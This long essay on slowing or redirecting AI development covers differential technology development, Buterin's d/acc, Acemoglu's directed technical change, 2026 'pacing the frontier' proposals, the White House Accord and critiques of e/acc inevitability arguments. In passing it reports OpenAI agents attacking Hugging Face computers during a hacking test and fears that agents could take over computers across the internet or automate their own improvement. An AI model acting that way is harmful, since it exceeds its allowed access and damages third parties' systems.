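Paying people to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them changes the order in which abilities arrive without stopping any of them. People steered technology in this way long before AI, and governments have sometimes done it well. Slowing frontier AI as a whole became a serious political proposal only in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies endorsed it.

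### Changing the order of arrival

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed the principle behind differential technology development, which calls for holding back the most dangerous technologies as well as speeding up the protective ones. The principle is compatible with his completion conjecture because even if every important capability eventually arrives, people can still try to influence which comes first.

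Suppose that engineered viruses will become easy to make in 10 years and a good defence will be ready in 13, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14 per cent. Researchers could cut it to 5 per cent by finishing the defence two years earlier, and a government could do the same by delaying the danger by two years. But if all research ran at half speed, the danger would arrive in year 20 and the defence in year 26, and the risk would rise to 26 per cent. A general slowdown would also leave ten more years to prepare in other ways, but a slowdown works best if it delays the danger more than the defence.

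Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues argued in 2022 that a technology can reduce risk in several ways. It can make a dangerous technology safer, as seat belts do for cars, or replace it, as solar panels replace coal. It can also protect people against an outside threat, as vaccines do.

Earlier research removed most of the delay in designing a covid vaccine but little of the delay in testing it. By 2017, researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Chinese scientists published the genome of the covid virus in January 2020, and within days the American company Moderna and government researchers had designed a vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, because trials and manufacturing took the rest of the year.

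Seat belts were available long before most people wore them. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers copy it. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one in seven people wore them. Most people started after states made wearing them compulsory, beginning with New York in 1984, and about nine in ten wear them now. An AI safeguard would likewise do nothing until companies adopted it, and a company that expects the safeguard to slow it down or drive away customers may wait until a law applies to its rivals too.

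### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a version of this idea in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He called it "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay costs lives. But he thinks AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies, and that the pursuit of profit will not lead people to invent things in the safest order.

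He wants people to build things that let them protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters against airborne disease, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that let the public correct false claims online. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains have long made it hard to conquer and, he argues, helped its people stay free.

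Defensive accelerationism is attractive mainly because it needs no agreement between rivals. A city that cleans the air in its schools is safer whatever other cities do. But some attacks are much faster than any defence. AISN's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, notes that an advanced model could help develop a vaccine after someone released a deadly pathogen, but many people would die before it was ready. A program that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, so the benefit depends on who uses it first and how quickly organisations install the fixes.

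Buterin doubts that defence will always be enough. In January 2025, he suggested that if milder rules failed, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would apply to all the chips or none, so no official could shut down one company and spare another. This would slow AI rather than redirect it, and it would require the central authority that he tries to avoid in the rest of his programme.

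### Paying for a different direction

The economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change explains how a government can influence what people invent. Researchers and companies work on whatever they expect to pay best, so taxes and subsidies can move them from one kind of technology to another. In 2012, Acemoglu and three co-authors applied the theory to clean and dirty energy. In simplified form:

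profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = *m* × (*C/D*)^*k*

*C* and *D* are the levels of clean and dirty technology, and *m* reflects prices, taxes and subsidies. If buyers can easily switch between the two technologies, *k* is above zero and research on the more advanced one is more profitable, which keeps that technology ahead.

Suppose dirty technology is four times as advanced as clean technology, and *k* and *m* are both 1. Clean research is then only a quarter as profitable, so nearly all researchers work on dirty technology and its lead grows. A subsidy that more than quadruples the return on clean research would move them to clean technology. If clean technology then improved by 7 per cent a year while dirty technology did not improve, it would catch up in about 20 years and the government could stop paying. If the government first waited ten years while dirty technology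 improved by 7 per cent a year, the subsidy would have to be nearly twice as large at the start and last about 30 years.

There is good evidence that prices can redirect innovation. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that when firms faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, they filed more patents on electric and hybrid cars and fewer on combustion engines.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson applied the argument to AI in *Power and Progress* (2023). They think companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that make workers more productive. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. If taxes add 28 per cent to the cost of a worker and 5 per cent to the cost of a machine, a worker who costs 100 dollars before tax costs 128 after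 it, while a machine that costs 120 before tax costs 126. The employer buys the machine, even though it uses more resources to do the same job.

Equal taxes would remove that incentive. They might not change research on frontier models much, because the same model can help a programmer or replace one. Governments can probably redirect how companies use AI more easily than what the laboratories build.

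### Two reasons steering often fails

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology early on, when they cannot yet foresee its effects, but by the time they can see the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol shows how a technology can become hard to remove before its harm is proven. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Two years later, some doctors warned that it could slowly poison the public, but they could not prove it. By the time researchers had good evidence, refineries and engines depended on lead. American regulators began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy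 to reverse, because better forecasts would not always be possible.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the dilemma to explain his company's past positions. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers of AI were foreseeable but their exact form was not, so detailed rules would probably have missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report accidents. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but disclosure only helps if a government later acts on it. By the summer of 2026, Amodei thought policy was at least a year behind the technology.

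The history of one AI safety method supports Dafoe's doubt that people can predict where a technical path will lead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly in the hope of making them safer. OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method improved models' behaviour, but it also helped make ChatGPT a success, which drew heavy investment into AI and sped up the technology's development.

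Dafoe's objection is weaker against measures that would be useful in almost any future. For example, testing sewage gives early warning of a new virus, whether it comes from a bat or a laboratory, and does little to help anyone make one.

### How the call to slow down developed in 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

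In June 2026, he called for binding rules under which independent experts would test powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. The government would be able to block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. But the review that President Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June was voluntary. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the administration had not even published its rules.

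On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers, who included senior executives, wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement had 1,224 signers, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that people at the laboratories were coming to think that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk starting one alone.

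"Pacing" meant something milder than a pause. One supporter quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car. The signers feared that AI would soon do all AI research by itself, and wanted to be able to control the acceleration that might follow. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one.

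Some people wanted to go further after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be working to make models more capable. He thought the situation had become so dangerous that a company would do better to stop even if no other company did, so the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma. He also thought its example would help others stop. This is again a stag hunt, but the danger is high enough that a company can stop with little trust that the others will.

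In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to remind them of their promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta had made similar promises in 2025 about models that reached a "critical" level of risk. OpenAI applied its critical threshold to Astra that month and locked the model down, but it did not want an extended pause, and Altman still intended to release the model soon. The promise led OpenAI to restrict one model for a while, and OpenAI itself decided when the conditions for lifting the restriction had been met.

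### September's proposals and their opponents

On 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in AI development. His first reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet.

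He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

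Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used that time to learn how to control them.

Musk replied that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Neither promised to train models more slowly. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that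 was winning. Both critics were right that Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. That interest doesn't make the danger imaginary, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

The administration was hostile to a slowdown. Trump considered the concerns exaggerated and attributed them to "very negative forces", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, also opposed one.

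Competition law was another obstacle. American law allows each company to slow down on its own, but generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers restrict competition among its members in the name of public safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing one.

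Congress could remove this obstacle. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026) describes a bill introduced in July that would settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. The bill has not left committee. The policy researcher Samuel Hammond has suggested instead using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used section 708 during the pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

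### China and the White House Accord

When Trump hosted Chinese leader Xi Jinping for a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit research. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear missiles until 1972.

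On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an order he signed that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in the federal government's official usage (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). The companies agreed to establish four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no new legal requirements (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026)).

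Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI launched a series of more independent AI products the same day. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Under the accord, companies agreed to check their models more carefully, while the president helped them build more of the computing power needed for faster development.

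In November, Amodei (2026) went beyond voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

On 2 December, Chinese policy advisers, who do not decide policy, rejected the idea of a slowdown. Their answer is unsurprising, because Amodei had promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and he wanted to keep the export controls on chips. Those terms make pacing much harder for Beijing to accept, although they make it easier to defend in Washington.

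| Date in 2026 | Step | What it bound anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei proposes compulsory tests | Nothing |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing |
| August | OpenAI restricts Astra | OpenAI followed its own policy for one model |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI followed |
| September | Trump and Xi meet | No limit on development |
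| 29 September | White House Accord | Six companies accepted voluntary controls and audits |
| November | Amodei outlines a law with speed limits | Nothing, though Anthropic took some first steps voluntarily |
| 3 December | White House sets deadlines under the accord | Companies agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |

### Whether development slowed

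No public measurement shows that AI development slowed after Amodei's call. A month later, in October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's restriction on Astra had little effect on how much computing the company did, because it used most of the idle chips for other models.

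Progress might have been even faster without these steps, but outsiders cannot check. Ball's kind of slowdown would be even harder to detect, since AI could advance much faster than it does now and still count as paced. Pacing is meaningful only if someone defines the speed limit before the companies reach it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested several ways to slow or redirect AI development. One is to require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Suppose a company's research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's newly added AI capacity has recently done. If the company has to set aside a fifth of its compute, the remainder returns to the old level in about three months. If it has to set aside half, this takes nine months. The rule could support a great deal of safety research, but it would delay other work only once, without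 changing its growth rate afterward.

A limit on growth would have a larger effect. If the company could expand its research compute by only 1.5-fold a year, it would have 3.4 times as much after three years instead of 15.6 times. By then it would be about 20 months behind, and the delay would grow every year. More efficient software would offset part of the delay.

The group also suggests requiring a safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Britain already requires one from the operators of offshore oil platforms. This requirement would delay an AI model until its developer could show that it was safe, so the most dangerous models would be delayed longest. But this works only if the regulator understands the evidence and has the power to refuse approval.

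### Which laws could slow it

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Can keep a model off the European market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Adds conditions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Adds conditions |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Adds conditions |
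| Compulsory tests with power to block | Proposed by Anthropic | Could delay releases |
| Speed limits on AI research by AI | Outlined by Amodei | Could slow development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not passed | Would stop some development in the United States |
| Verified international halt | Proposed | Would stop frontier development in the countries that joined |

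California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours. New York's legislature passed a version that also barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law leaves this out. A company that publishes its plans and reports its accidents on time can therefore train and release models as fast as it likes in both states. New York's law covers only companies with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars, and the state can fine them at most 1 million dollars for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of their yearly revenue.

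These laws can still affect development indirectly. An incident report may frighten customers or provide evidence for a stricter law, which is how Amodei hoped transparency would work.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can delay a product in Europe, and the threat of losing European customers may make a company more careful everywhere, but the company can keep training its next model in the meantime.

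American federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic's head of public policy has asked for a national testing law that could block unsafe models. Such a law could slow development if companies could not earn money from a model until it passed the tests, but they could still use the model in their own laboratories, where it might do the most to speed up research. Amodei's November outline addresses this gap by proposing limits on the research itself.

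### A ban or a halt

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw AI systems that are far more capable than people or that have certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected that the ban would cover existing AI. Such a ban is hard to draft because a narrow definition lets companies approach superintelligence step by step, while a broad one outlaws useful products. In November, Casar set a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely.

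An American ban would not bind anyone in China. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty meant to solve this problem. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Owners would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would in practice need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

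Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but not against a halt that China joins and inspectors can verify. His other objections would still apply, because a halt would delay the benefits of AI and he believes companies can build it safely. The immediate obstacle is political, since the American administration opposes even a slowdown and Chinese advisers have rejected one.

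The treaty would also have to deal with better training methods. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then in five years a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what would take about 180 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Inspectors can count chips in a building but would find it much harder to tell what a small group of researchers was working on.

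## If a technology is coming anyway, is there reason to hasten it?

A verified halt to advanced AI needs two rival governments to agree, and neither has offered to. Some people conclude that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that it is sensible to hasten it. Their position combines a prediction that AI will come, a judgement that its arrival will be good, and advice to speed it up.

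### Effective accelerationism

The most ambitious defence of that advice comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos and is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*:

1. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, which is roughly dispersed heat.
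2. Living things do this, and more of them do it faster, so life multiplies. Intelligence helps life find more energy.
3. Companies and states compete for resources like larger organisms. Capitalism steers resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence too.
4. Regulators cannot model such a complicated system, and they slow its adaptation when they suppress variety.
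5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow, even if intelligence has to leave biological bodies behind.

The physics supports much less than this. The theorem behind the first step compares a process with its reverse. It explains why a dropped cup shatters and never reassembles itself, but it does not rank a civilisation's possible futures. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last for billions of years. Nor is turning free energy into heat faster necessarily better, since a fire that destroys a city does so faster than the people living there did.

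Even if the universe did favour growth, that would not make growth good. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will feed younger organisms. According to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, supporters tend to answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That answer predicts an outcome without showing that the outcome is good.

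The prediction also fits poorly with the movement's purpose. Its manifesto, quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, holds that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". But the investor Joe Lonsdale says in *Accelerate or Die!* that Verdon started e/acc as a counterforce to movements for lower growth and warnings of AI catastrophe. A counterforce would be needed only if those movements and warnings could slow technology down.

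### The techno-capital machine

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) describes a spiral in which technology lowers prices, buyers spend what they save on other things, and entrepreneurs invent new goods to meet the demand. He thinks the spiral can continue forever because human wants are endless. He takes the name "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land. In Land's version people are temporary hosts, but Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us".

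Andreessen is less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and he supports it to "ensure" that the spiral continues. He complains that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear power stations that he says President Nixon called for, and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is "open, not predetermined". His call to push technology forward is consistent with this, because he thinks others could succeed in holding it back.

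Most of his case is about technology's benefits. He writes that AI could prevent so many deaths that slowing it down is "a form of murder", and that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. He also calls innovation "inherently philanthropic", citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. But other people can also bear most of an innovation's harm, as when companies sold leaded petrol and did not pay for the damage it did to children's brains.

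### Hasten it or wait for others

Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize rely much more on inevitability. They expect full automation to outcompete tools that assist workers in nearly every job, because the number of workers limits how much those tools can do. In their example, a vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room at a time, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They write that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to ...".

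They argue separately that full automation is desirable because it would bring enormous wealth and medical cures that lengthen billions of lives. They also concede that delay "may be possible" even where prevention is not. This undermines their choice between hastening automation and waiting for others, since people could also try to delay it. Their advice concerns the timing of automation, which their prediction that it will come does not address.

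### Why the advice does not follow

It can make sense to hasten a bad event if it is certain to happen. Ski patrols set off small avalanches with explosives, because the snow will slide anyway and it is better that it slides while the slope is empty. Delay can be worthwhile even when an event is almost certain and very welcome. When a woman goes into labour at 28 weeks, doctors often try to hold off the birth for a day or two so that drugs have time to help the baby's lungs mature. Some good outcomes are not certain at all, such as the end of smallpox, which disappeared only because health workers spent years tracing cases and vaccinating people.

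The political theorist Jodi Dean (2026), in *The inevitability fetish*, makes a similar point about AI. She thinks people conflate the claims that we can't stop it, that we shouldn't, and that we should build and spread it as fast as we can. Nobody reasons this way about death, which is more certain than any technology. People try to postpone it, and it would be monstrous to conclude that it should come sooner because it is inevitable.

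To justify hastening a technology, someone has to show that it would be better for it to arrive sooner and that their own effort would speed it up.

### The idle argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* defines fatalism as the view that the future is inevitable and people are powerless to shape it. In *de Fato* (44 BC), Cicero gives a famous ancient argument for doing nothing on these grounds, which goes roughly like this. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor won't help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

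The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. He replied that some events are fated together with the actions that produce them. Laius could not be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he slept with a woman. In the same way, it may be fated that you will recover because you will call a doctor.

Technology is clearly of this kind, since an automated economy can't arrive unless people automate it. Barnett and colleagues say that the same technologies will come "regardless of what choices we make now". Taken literally, this is the mistake Chrysippus identified. They could instead mean that no single person's or company's choice matters because someone else would do the work, which is a better argument and one that can be quantified.

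### When one team out of ten withdraws

Suppose ten teams are trying to build a technology, and each has a constant chance of success of 0.1 a year. Together they succeed at a rate of 1 a year, so the expected wait is one year. If one team withdraws, the rate falls to 0.9 and the expected wait rises to 1/0.9, or 1.11 years, which is about 41 days longer.

The technology is practically certain to arrive whether ten teams work on it or nine. The chance that none has succeeded after ten years is e^−10, or 0.005 per cent, with ten teams and e^−9, or 0.012 per cent, with nine. So one participant can make a real difference to when a technology arrives, even if its arrival is inevitable.

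| What happens | Expected wait | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All ten teams continue | 365 days | None |
| One team withdraws | 406 days | 41 days later |
| One withdraws, but the others replace 85 per cent of its work | 371 days | 6 days later |
| One withdraws, and the others work 5 per cent more slowly without its published results | 427 days | 62 days later |
| Two teams withdraw | 456 days | 91 days later |
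| An eleventh team joins | 332 days | 33 days sooner |

The last row gives the argument for Mechanize's advice. But if adding a team brings the technology forward by a month, removing one must delay it by about as much. Barnett and colleagues therefore can't claim that joining matters without accepting that abstaining does too.

The delay depends heavily on the replacement rate. A team that withdraws delays success by less than a week if the other teams take over 85 per cent of its work. For individuals the effect is usually tiny. If a thousand engineers contribute equally, losing one delays success by about nine hours, or by less than an hour if the employer finds a substitute who is 90 per cent as good. Scarce experts are harder to replace. Drago points out that Meta made a billion-dollar offer to one AI researcher and then reportedly had to add 500 million, which no company would do if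 it could easily find someone else.

Real teams also differ in how soon they would finish. If the leader would finish in 12 months and the runner-up in 15, the leader's withdrawal would delay the technology by three months. Withdrawal by a team far behind would not delay it at all.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

If a technology would save lives, delaying it leads to deaths it could have prevented. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent all those deaths, about 7 million people would die because of a 41-day delay.

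But those deaths amount to about 0.085 per cent of the people alive, and Bostrom is writing about a technology that might kill everyone. If 41 more days of safety research cut the chance of this from 10 per cent to 9.9, the delay would on average save more lives than were lost during it. Andreessen's charge of murder leaves out the lives that delay might save. If the extra time does not improve safety, though, he is right that people die for no reason.

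Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it does not kill them. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death, *x*, satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

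This model compares launching now with never launching, whereas most advocates of caution want to launch later. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, a low initial risk usually favours launching at once, and a higher one favours waiting, typically for less than ten years. Waits are longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because the danger is soon small if it improves fast and waiting achieves little if it barely improves. For many parameter settings, he favours developing the system quickly until it is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

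These results count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. He says in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

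A withdrawal can also change which team finishes first. Suppose six of the ten teams are careful, with a 5 per cent chance that their AI causes a disaster, and four are reckless, with a 20 per cent chance. The overall risk is 11 per cent. If a careful team withdraws, the risk rises to 11.7 per cent, so the withdrawal helps only if the remaining teams use the 41 days to reduce the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. If a reckless team withdraws, the risk falls to 10 per cent even if nobody uses the time.

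This is the best argument for staying in a race one dislikes, and several AI companies have used it. But every company is inclined to count itself among the careful ones, and the argument supports taking part only while the company really is more careful than its rivals. That gives it a reason to spend on safety rather than to go faster.

### Two replies to Mechanize

Drago calls the Mechanize position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved and who is damned. He thinks it appeals to people because it frees them from blame. He also finds it inconsistent that Mechanize's essay ends by advertising for engineers, and compares this to Marx predicting a revolution and then writing a pamphlet to bring it about. Drago argues that someone who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it.

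Chrysippus's answer works against Drago here. Marx could say the revolution was inevitable partly because people like him would write pamphlets. Mechanize, which wants to employ some of the engineers who would automate work, can likewise say automation will come because engineers will choose to work on it. But then it has to admit that automation depends on their choices.

Drago has a stronger argument about timing. He thinks there will be a large market for AI that helps people compete with automated workers, because anyone whose job is threatened will pay for it. But if companies automate enough jobs first, those customers will lose their income and investors will have no reason to develop the tools. This is another example of path dependence. If Drago is right, a delay could change which kind of AI prevails as well as when it arrives. Barnett and colleagues would answer that full automation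 will eventually outcompete workers with better tools. That may be true of cleaning rooms, but it is less clear for work such as teaching or nursing, where many people want a human to be involved.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Mechanize treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He argues that people have become better at acting together over the centuries, and that a civilisation able to form intentions and carry them out could choose its path through the tech tree. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. On this view, delay could also give people time to build better institutions, a benefit that Bostrom's model of safety research leaves out, though Kulveit doesn't show that the institutions would be ready in time.

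He also suspects that people who have staked their careers and fortunes on automation will work hard not to see that they have a choice. Even if this is true, it does not make their argument wrong. Barnett defends speeding up AI on the grounds that it could save billions of lives and that a pause would not make a violent takeover by AI meaningfully less likely. His conclusion would be much harder to defend if a pause did reduce that risk.

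### Predictions that help to come true

A prediction, even a true one, can cause what it predicts only if people believe it. In 1948, Robert Merton, the sociologist who later wrote about multiple discovery, called such a prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit had their own word, "hyperstition", for fictions that make themselves real. A common example is "cyberspace", which the novelist William Gibson invented in the early 1980s and which programmers then set out to build. Land treats hyperstition as a positive feedback loop that includes culture, in which a story attracts believers, they act on it, and the results make the story more convincing. He often describes the loop in occult terms, but it can work through ordinary behaviour,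 like that of Merton's depositors.

Talk of inevitability could work in this way. Investors are more willing to fund a technology they think is certain to arrive, and engineers are more willing to work on it. Rivals also become less willing to hold back. In the earlier racing game with a danger of 2, a player does better by holding back only if the other player is more likely than not to do the same. If talk of an unstoppable race lowers each player's estimate of that chance from 60 to 40 per cent, both will race, even though the technology has not changed.

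The best experimental evidence comes from music. In a 2008 study, the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts let about 12,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and see how often others had downloaded each one. For some listeners, they reversed the figures so that the least popular songs looked like the most popular. Belief in these figures made a large difference, and most songs moved towards their false ranking. But it didn't completely override quality, since the very best songs recovered over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

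Evidence about technology is less direct. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going partly by planning to meet it. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) describes Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi's research on "projectories", the confident plans that NASA scientists draw up for future missions, which help teams work together through years of uncertain funding. boyd adds that venture capitalists want to hear the same certainty in sales pitches. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study which found that China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable in their AI policy documents. According to the study, this locks governments in, because investments require returns and promises have to be kept. However, Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and nobody has measured how much faster AI has developed because people thought it inevitable.

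Confident predictions also fail. In the early 1970s, American officials expected the country to have about a thousand nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Confidence in a technology can fund its development without creating demand for it. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because its leaders thought virtual worlds would be the next internet, and the division building them has lost more than 60 billion dollars since 2020.

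### Inevitability as a political claim

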